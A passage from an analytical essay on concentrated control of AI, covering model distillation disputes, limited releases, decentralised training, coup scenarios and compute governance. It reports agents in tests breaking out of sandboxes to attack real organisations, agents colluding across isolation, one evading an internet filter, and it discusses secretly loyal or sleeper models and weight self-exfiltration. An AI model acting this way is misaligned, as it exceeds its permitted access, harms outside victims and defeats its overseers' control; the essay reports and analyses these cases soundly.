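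Zuckerberg's position is consistent with this. He wants more open-weight models and opposes restrictions on foreign ones, but he supports American export controls on advanced chips. These controls can limit how many copies of a model a country runs, but they can hardly stop it from running one. Meta says Muse Spark, for example, can run on two Apple desktop computers.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

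Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop competitors from learning from what a model writes. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The imitator gets some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights, but still needs its own chips for training. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Meta's licence allows anyone to distil Muse Spark. The disputes of 2026 were about Chinese companies that allegedly distilled American models without permission.

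Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and said the companies got access through resellers. It identified them from technical records, which it said matched the profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

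Buying answers on this scale is cheap compared with training a frontier model. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 160 billion tokens. Anthropic now charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, so the output would cost about $3.2 million, plus the charge for input.

It is much harder to tell how much the imitators gained. Those 160 billion tokens would make up less than 2% of a 10-trillion-token training set, but a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can matter a lot. Anthropic claimed that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its post gives the number of exchanges but doesn't compare models trained with and without Claude's answers, so it can't establish this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the accusations to argue for export controls, which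 it has long supported. Fortune (2026) discussed the complaint alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

In a White House memorandum to federal departments on 23 April (NSTM-4), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. They used jailbreaks and networks of proxy accounts, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Kratsios also warned that the resulting products could appear to match American models on selected benchmarks, and that their makers could strip out safety measures, as ASIS International reported. If he was right about the benchmarks, distillation would make the lag behind American models look shorter than it is.

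The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the offenders accountable, according to The Next Web, but it did not impose penalties. A bill that a House committee had advanced the day before would require a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

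China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. Its embassy in Washington said that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Users had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This may be a sign of distillation, but a model can also pick up the name from Claude's answers on public websites. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

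The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic released that model in June, and the American export order took it offline for 19 days, so Moonshot would have had at most a few weeks with it before launching K3. That was long enough to use Fable 5's answers in a late stage of training, but K3 must have acquired most of its abilities in other ways, possibly including distillation of older Claude models.

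In September, Anthropic made the more specific claim that Moonshot had secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi users to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts and presented the answers as Kimi's own, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Anthropic said Moonshot then trained Kimi on those answers. If Moonshot did forward the requests, those users were using a different model from the one they had chosen, which is the deception by a deployer that Ansari warned about. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as reported by Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

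By then, American agencies had widened the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic named in February. Their advisory of 8 September said the distillation had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, added that the advisory offered no evidence. These replies dispute that distillation is wrong and that the Americans have proved their case, but don't address the account records Anthropic described.

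Developers cannot easily block distillation without also blocking customers. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared finding distillation among ordinary requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about suspected attempts, which should help them recognise an operation that uses several companies' models.

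Anyone who stole the weights would have the original model instead of an imitation. A model that copied its own weights to outside machines would also escape its developer's control.

### Limited releases

A developer can make its best model harder to imitate by letting fewer people use it, so a limited release may help its business as well as public safety. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had described Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest cyber-risk level in its safety framework.

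Critics of such limits suspect commercial motives. A model with fewer users needs fewer chips, and Anthropic says it is short of them. Competitors also get fewer answers to train on, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity.

The commercial explanation fits Mythos Preview better than Astra. Anthropic held back the whole model. Whatever its reasons, doing so would save chips and hinder imitators. OpenAI held back one group of abilities and sold the rest, which saved few chips, still let competitors learn from Astra's other outputs, and presumably cost it sales to security companies.

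The timing of later releases could help to show why a developer limited access to a model. A developer that mainly lacks chips should widen access when new ones arrive, while one that is mainly worried about misuse should do so when its safeguards improve. Anthropic's next step, releasing Fable 5 to the public in June, fits both explanations because it came a month after the company leased Colossus 1 and the model had extensively tested safeguards.

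A company that publishes weights can still set limits of this kind. Mistral gives selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a version of Large 4 specialised for cyber work, while anyone can download the general version. Mistral acknowledges that the general version could make real attacks easier, but reports that, as published, it refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in the company's own tests. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

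Limits on closed models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

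## Experiments in spreading training and use over many sites

The open-weight model that helped Hugging Face came from a developer with a large cluster of chips. Publishing weights lets more people use a model, but whoever owns or rents such clusters still decides which models get made. Several groups have tried to train models without a large cluster, using scattered machines connected over the internet. This works, but the largest well-documented run used only about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a frontier model.

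### Why training chips exchange data constantly

At each step of training, groups of chips divide a batch of text between them. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a set of proposed changes to the model's weights that would help it predict that group's share of the text better. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same change before starting the next batch. In a data centre, chips update each other like this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

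A gradient has about one number for each parameter, so one exchange is about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is:

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits

Sending the data for one exchange when training a trillion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link and 16 seconds over a terabit link. Training may need hundreds of thousands of exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number for DeepSeek-V3 at about 235,000. With that many, the exchanges would take almost 12 years over the 10-gigabit link and about six weeks over the terabit link.

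Every chip also has to finish its share before the next step can begin, so one broken chip can stop thousands. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. A company that owns its cluster can replace the chip and restart from a saved version of the model. A network whose volunteers may leave every few minutes would make hardly any progress that way.

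### Exchanging less, and less often

Most attempts to train over slow links build on a method from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. Each site gets a full copy of the model and trains it alone for up to hundreds of steps. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved from the shared starting point:

shared change = average over all sites of (site's new weights − old shared weights)

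The method updates the shared weights using this average and some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues training from the new weights. With eight sites, the resulting model was as good as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. In the trillion-parameter example, that would cut the time spent on exchanges over the 10-gigabit link from 12 years to about nine days.

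The copies drift apart between exchanges, and this gets worse with more sites. Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the training compute. By naive extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster for the same result.

Sites can also send less in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each site send only the largest changes, one number in 64, and save the rest for later rounds. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. This would shrink the 2 TB update to about 27 GB, which would take 22 seconds to send over the 10-gigabit link.

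These methods require every site to hold the whole model. Avraham and colleagues instead gave each machine a few of the model's layers, so that machines with little memory could take part. The machines have to pass intermediate results from one to the next. For one passage of about 4,000 tokens, those results come to 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The researchers designed the model so that its intermediate results take up a hundredth of the space.

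### The largest runs over the internet

Volunteers had already shown that training over many sites could work on a small scale. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run they finished in 22 days that would have taken eight Nvidia V100 chips more than three months. The table compares three larger runs.

| Run | Parameters | Machines at once | Efficiency | Training compute (operations) |
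|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes with 8 H100s each | Chips calculating 83–96% of the time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 17 participants on average, with at least 8 B200s each | Chips calculating 94.5% of the time | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of the organiser's | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of computing power | 3.1 × 10^22 |

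*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Goddard and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run that used machines on three continents, supplied by 30 independent providers. Prime Intellect, the company that organised the run, reports that the chips were calculating 83% of the time when the run spanned continents and 96% when all the machines were in the United States. The model was weak, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in tests by Lidin and colleagues. Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored higher. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group trained over the internet, scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing.

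Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, a similar-sized model trained in an ordinary cluster on somewhat more text. It came slightly behind both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The training data differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spreading out the training, but it does rule out a large loss of quality at this scale. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was far behind the best models of its time.

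Participants in the Covenant-72B training run trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues report this exchange time for connections limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But an update for a model of this size is about 2 GB and would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. The figures would be consistent if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case the run needed much faster connections than most homes have.

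Pluralis-8B is the best test of training on unreliable machines. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anybody intervening. A comparison run on a dedicated cluster covered the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the two runs' errors stayed close. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of the unreliable machines but not of the compression.

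0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it had already trained an even larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025. It has promised to retrain the model in public and release the weights, which would give outsiders something to test. Until then, this is only the company's claim, and the parameter count doesn't show how long the model was trained or how good it was.

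### How far these runs are from the frontier

Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI's training run for Grok 4, the largest known in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly 1,000 times as many as for Covenant-72B and 16,000 times as many as for Pluralis-8B. Newer frontier models have probably widened the gap.

The compute used in the largest decentralised training runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, while the compute used in frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years. But Covenant-72B, trained about 15 months after INTELLECT-1, used only eight times as much compute, which is growth of about fivefold a year. At that rate decentralised training would only keep pace with frontier runs, though two runs are too few to establish a new trend.

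Epoch AI thinks finding enough chips will be harder than coping with slow connections. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4's training took. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, comparable to a gigawatt AI site, but the equipment's owners expect to be paid. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade.

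The trials so far have involved small sums. At the earlier estimate of $2.50 per chip-hour, and assuming each H100 does 350 trillion useful operations a second, the same training in one rented cluster would cost about $60,000 for Pluralis-8B and $1 million for Covenant-72B, compared with about $1 billion for Grok 4. The trials are therefore weak evidence of whether enough people would contribute to a frontier run, particularly since scattered machines do less useful training for the same computing power. Using chips that would otherwise sit idle could offset this loss, but an organiser paying full price for chips would do better to rent a cluster.

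### Who controlled the shared runs

Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, let outsiders apply to join the run but kept a lot of control. Its admission software gave each machine a short-lived credential, which the company could decline to renew. The company's own machines handled the first and last parts of the model, so it could have stopped the run by switching them off.

Most contributors used consumer graphics cards, but the median machine had 504 GB of main memory, which suggests that many were servers rather than ordinary home computers. Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, which few people have at home. If they rented these chips from cloud companies, the run spread decisions about training over more people without adding any chip owners. Participants also exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so an outage there could have interrupted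 all of them.

The organisers of Covenant-72B published its weights. Pluralis hopes to make future models impossible to copy by ensuring that no participant holds all the weights. The contributors could then sell access to the model together and recover their costs. Pluralis-8B did not fully test this idea. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but Pluralis had machines working on every part of the model and saved its progress every 500 steps, so the company could presumably have assembled the whole model.

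Open participation also raises the question of who is responsible for a model such as Covenant-72B, which at least 70 participants helped to train. The organisers of these runs chose the training data and reported the results, so they were the obvious party to hold to account. A run without an organiser might have nobody clearly responsible for testing or withdrawing the model.

### One developer with several sites

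*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community runs from runs in which a hyperscaler links its own distant clusters. Large developers have stronger practical reasons to spread out, because several gigawatts of power are hard to find in one place. They can also afford dedicated fibre. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

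Epoch AI also designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange full gradients at every step. With links of 6 million gigabits a second, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, compared with almost five seconds for the calculation in each step. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power for them.

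Slower links may be enough if the sites exchange updates less often. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It used a version of DiLoCo in which sites don't wait for one another, so a failure at one site does not stop the rest. Gemma 4 models trained this way performed as well on benchmarks as those trained conventionally.

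The evidence that this method would help at a much larger scale comes from simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, models 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average. Ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure would make useful use of 40% of the available chip time, while 16 independent groups would make useful use of 86%. But Meta's 419 interruptions average one for every six years of a chip's running time. At that rate, the simulation suggests that the figure for ordinary training would be roughly 70–80%, so the benefit would be much smaller.

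Spreading a run over several sites protects it from a local fire or power cut, but leaves the same company in charge.

### Running a model in many places

Inference is easier to divide than training, because one user's conversation doesn't depend on anyone else's. Each site needs to receive the weights only once per version. Copying Mistral Large 4's 1,050 GB over a 10-gigabit link takes 14 minutes, after which the sites can run independently. Cost seems to be the obstacle for small clouds, since running DeepSeek-R1 on a small system costs an estimated 80 times as much per token as on a large one.

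A personal machine gives its owner the most control. The heavily compressed version of Large 4 that ran on one Apple desktop produced about 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough to read along with. Running nonstop for a year, it would produce about 470 million tokens, worth roughly $1,000 at Mistral's own price. A computer with 512 GB of memory probably costs several times that. People who run such a model at home are mostly paying for privacy and the assurance that nobody can cut off their access.

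Several smaller machines can share a model that is too large for any one of them, but each token then has to pass through all of them in turn. The median network delay for contributors to Pluralis-8B was 28 milliseconds. With seven machines in a chain and that delay at each hop, a token would take about 0.2 seconds, which would limit each conversation to about five tokens a second even if computation were instant. The chain can process many conversations at once to keep the machines busy, but a long reasoning task would still take hours.

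Slow answers matter less when no user is waiting, as in reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts at problems, which took four times as much compute as updating the weights. The nodes could use weights that were a few steps out of date, so they didn't have to wait for each update. However, Prime Intellect ran the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

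The Decentralization Research Center reports that working alternatives to the big providers already exist. Its report *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026) covers nearly thirty systems, institutions and standards, and finds that only chip-making and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. Because the report draws on interviews with people who build or study these alternatives, it is stronger evidence that they exist than that they are cheap or reliable.

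Users of a volunteer network also have to trust strangers. The machine that runs a model's first layers receives the user's text, and any machine in the chain can return a wrong result. Covenant-72B's organisers could check a participant's update by measuring whether it reduced the model's errors on known text, but a user's question has no known answer to check against. The network could run each request on two chains and compare the results, but that would double the computation.

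## Whether few owners make abuse or oversight easier

Training over scattered machines is still far from the frontier, so a handful of companies will probably run the most capable models for some time. Some researchers fear that this will let one person do things that used to take thousands of willing helpers. Others see an opportunity for oversight, because a government can inspect and stop a few large sites more easily than many small ones. Both views could be right. In 2026 two developers halted some of their own work after their models broke into other organisations' systems, but outsiders did not learn of some of the break-ins until months later.

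### How a leader could do without helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the fear in detail. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse or tell a journalist. Military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

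If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would no longer need these people's consent. Fear of falling behind a rival would give armies a reason to automate even if they saw the danger. A plotter would need only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

The leader would also need the AI systems to be loyal, meaning that they follow one person's orders even when the law forbids it. A head of state, who is often the formal commander of the armed forces, could demand this loyalty openly by insisting that military systems obey their commander. If designers train a system to follow both the law and the commander but don't settle which comes first, it may carry out some illegal orders.

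An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to train the next model to favour him, and each model could then train its successor the same way. Eventually an army might buy a system that passes every test and later takes part in a coup.

A small group could have abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else has. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, as AI speeds up the leader's research, or as a government merges several developers into one project. Inside each developer, executives could restrict access to a dangerous model for security reasons but exempt themselves. If AI had also replaced most of the researchers, few people would be left to notice the exemption.

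These dangers reinforce one another. An executive with openly obedient research systems could use them to plant a secret loyalty, and auditors with weaker models might not find it.

Forethought says all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but the report describes such deception as basic and easy to discover. These experiments show that training can produce hidden behaviour, but not that an executive could get it past colleagues, auditors and an army's own tests.

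### What the argument needs

| Step | Chips | Weights | Capability not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers, officials and engineers | Enough to run the workforce, owned or rented | Not needed if a developer supplies the model | Running whole institutions without people |
| Systems openly obey one person | Few beyond those that run the workforce | Access to the weights or the system prompt | Little beyond the step above |
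| Systems secretly obey one person | Some, for extra training | Needed, with control over training | A loyalty that survives expert audits and passes to later models |
| A few people have abilities that others lack | Large amounts, for research and many copies | Needed, to keep others out | A lead big enough to defeat a state |

None of these steps requires owning chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and their executives are in a much better position to plant a secret loyalty in a model than a chip owner without access to the model's weights. Figures on who owns the world's chips are therefore a poor guide to who could attempt a coup, though they help identify who could interrupt one.

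The number of copies matters less than what each copy can do. Forethought thinks an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if each were as efficient as a human brain. The estimates given earlier for that year ranged from 230,000 to 2.3 billion. Even 230,000 copies could staff several ministries if they could do the officials' jobs, but a larger number wouldn't make up for a lack of ability.

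Small groups already sometimes have AI tools that the public lacks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access to strong cyber capabilities to selected users. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, which leaves little time to use exclusive access to overthrow a government. Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI does most AI research. Much of the disagreement about exclusive access is about how much AI would speed up that research.

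Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a pathway to that outcome does not automatically support the other steps. They also distinguish a disaster from permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A ruler whose officials and soldiers were AIs running in a few data centres would still depend on electricity, spare parts and technicians. Until robots could do the technicians' work too, the people who kept the sites running could bring down the government by refusing to work.

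### Abuse that needs no new capabilities

A company can abuse its position without overthrowing a government. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews how concentration affects rights in the European Union. Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's contracts and technical choices set important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. The risk to rights is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily switch providers, cannot see how the company makes decisions and have no effective way to get them reviewed.

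OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor was fairly mild in that programmers could pick another model from the same menu. A hospital that had built its work around one model would be worse off if the developer quietly changed how that model ranked treatments, which the developer could do today by editing the system prompt.

Marciniak also points out that researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier models. Universities often get that power as cloud credits from the same companies, so concentration can weaken independent oversight even if no company intends it to. The review uses individual cases to examine how such harms arise, but doesn't measure how common they are.

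### Why a few large sites are easier to oversee

The opposite argument draws heavily on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes chips as the part of AI that governments can most easily regulate. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a big building, permits and a lot of electricity, although a determined owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. Regulators can count the chips and calculate their computing power. They can also track where new chips go because few companies make them.

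A government could use these properties to require reports. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told American companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters that could do more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. No publicly known model had reached the training threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. Grok 4 was later trained with about five times that many operations, but President Trump had revoked the order by then.

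A government could also set conditions for using chips. Under one proposal, a developer would have to show a cloud company the results of an audit before a large deployment, and the cloud company would withdraw access if the developer broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues would let regulators decide which developers qualify, because a cloud company makes money by approving them. Such a system would be practical with five hyperscalers but much harder to run with 5,000 small cloud companies.

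Other proposals would build the rules into the hardware. A chip could slow down or stop unless a regulator kept renewing its digital licence. A training run could start only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as unlocking some nuclear weapons takes more than one authorised person. Sastry and colleagues call these mechanisms unproven and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

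Rules for large sites work best against dangers that appear first in the largest models, because compute is a poorer guide to other dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the order's general threshold, though the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A narrow model of that size could be dangerous without needing a large site. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through.

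A harder problem is that whoever enforces the rules may abuse them. An official who can switch off a reckless developer can also switch off one the president dislikes, and a hacker who took over the mechanism could do the same. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one person to act alone, but gives every signatory a veto. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these risks and recommend legal and procedural safeguards. These would help against a careless company or an overzealous agency, but much less against a head of state who was already dismantling such limits, one of the cases that worry Forethought.

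### The pauses of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

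OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

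OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past an internet filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

The pauses support the claim that concentrated AI work is easy to stop. Each company could halt much of its frontier work without anyone cutting the power or seizing chips. If dozens of independent groups had been training the same model, somebody would have had to persuade all of them to stop.

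The incidents are much less encouraging about visibility. The victim of the July attack reported it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. An inspector who counted the chips or read the electricity meter would probably have seen nothing unusual, since agents breaking into a website don't necessarily use more power than agents taking a test. Catching the attack would have required monitoring what the agents sent over the network.

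As far as is publicly known, OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily and chose what to stop and when to resume. A few others might have been able to force a pause. A board can overrule its chief executive. The companies that own the chips could have suspended service if their contracts allowed it for security risks, as AWS's standard agreement does, but they had financial reasons not to. In June, the federal government had cut off Fable 5 within hours by using an export control on access by foreigners, but it might have needed a different legal power to stop American staff from training a model in America.

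All of them would first have had to know that something was wrong, and they could have learned this only from the developer or from a victim able to trace the attack.

### Rival firms and divided authority

Spreading AI chips over more companies limits how far ahead any one person can get, but it doesn't restrain anyone inside a company. If ten companies each owned a tenth of the world's AI chips and trained equally good models, each chief executive would face nine rivals able to test the company's products and defend against its hacking tools. But each chief executive would have as much power over their own staff and model weights as the head of a single company that owned all the chips, and ten people could abuse that power instead of one.

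A single national project could require a dozen people to approve every change to its model's weights and still leave the country with only one supplier and no independent developer able to check its work. Forethought advises against merging developers unless a merger is needed to reduce other risks, though it accepts that a merger could ease the race between companies and make the weights harder to steal.

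The proposed checks on firms aim to keep comparable AI capabilities spread among several groups. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI would not be enough for a coup. This fails if all the suppliers build on the same developer's model, so Forethought also wants them to use models from different developers. Forethought would also give auditors, legislators from all the main parties and AI safety institutes access to capabilities that are too dangerous to release publicly.

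Giving more people access to a hacking model increases the risk that someone will misuse it. Forethought would therefore give cyber tools first to the people who protect critical systems, while sharing help with strategy much more widely. Hugging Face's trouble with restricted closed models in July supports giving defenders access first.

The proposed controls within a firm resemble the rules that stop bank employees from approving their own loans. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review every change to the code. The company would log how staff use its most powerful models, and these controls would have to cover even its most senior executives. Forethought proposes keeping people in charge of separate stages even after AI could do all the work, which would slow the company down.

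Outside evaluators would have to examine a model's weights, its training data and the code that produced them, because a secretly loyal model would behave well if they only tested it by chatting. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse that access. Forethought suggests that internal teams could do the deepest checks instead, but those teams would work for the executives they were checking.

A determined chief executive could abolish many of these controls. Forethought replies that abolishing an established control is difficult, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. It also points out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms on its own. These points are a good reason to expect fewer opportunistic attempts, but a weaker reason to expect the controls to stop a leader who has planned for years and already commands obedient AI systems.

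The compute owner could be another check on a developer's chief executive when the two are different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI rent compute from companies that could, in principle, refuse to start a training run without an outside signature. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models on chips they own, so they lack this check. Relying on a supplier leaves a developer exposed, but it may also protect the public from the developer, provided that the supplier knows enough to act and isn't colluding with the developer.

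### What surveys and official reviews add

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

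"Power centralization" ranked fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. On average, the experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and 11% if they adopted pragmatic, cost-effective ones. All the experts could name three main concerns, and 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

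The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup, because the survey's definition of power centralization includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, the collapse of democracy worldwide or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. For scale, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX more than $100 billion for chips. An expert who imagined a dictatorship could therefore give the same answer as one who imagined an expensive monopoly.

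The 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% measures uncertainty in the average estimate, not the spread of individual experts' estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and more so for risks with no historical record, such as power centralization. They also warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than forecasters with good track records.

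The experts also gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers and governments, and comparatively little to infrastructure providers. This seems to weaken the case for governing AI through chips, but the survey grouped companies that supply data with those that supply chips. It also asked who was responsible, not where rules would be easiest to enforce.

The official scientific reviews treat the subject more briefly. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It found that a few companies still dominated the market, and that a fault in one widely used model could affect hospitals and banks at the same time.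 It also found little research on predicting or preventing such failures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its contents list no section on market concentration, although a foreword by India's technology minister says the report reviews concentration of power. Someone in the writing group had probably thought of the subject, since Davidson, Hadshar and Sastry were all members, and the missing section does not mean that the experts found the risk to be small.

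None of this work measures the probability that concentrated control of AI will lead to a seizure of power. Forethought's scenarios describe how a coup could happen, but not how often the necessary conditions occur together. The Delphi figures are averages of beliefs, and the safety reports summarise other people's research. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but the people behind those coups all needed others to cooperate, so the record can't show how often coups would succeed without that cooperation.
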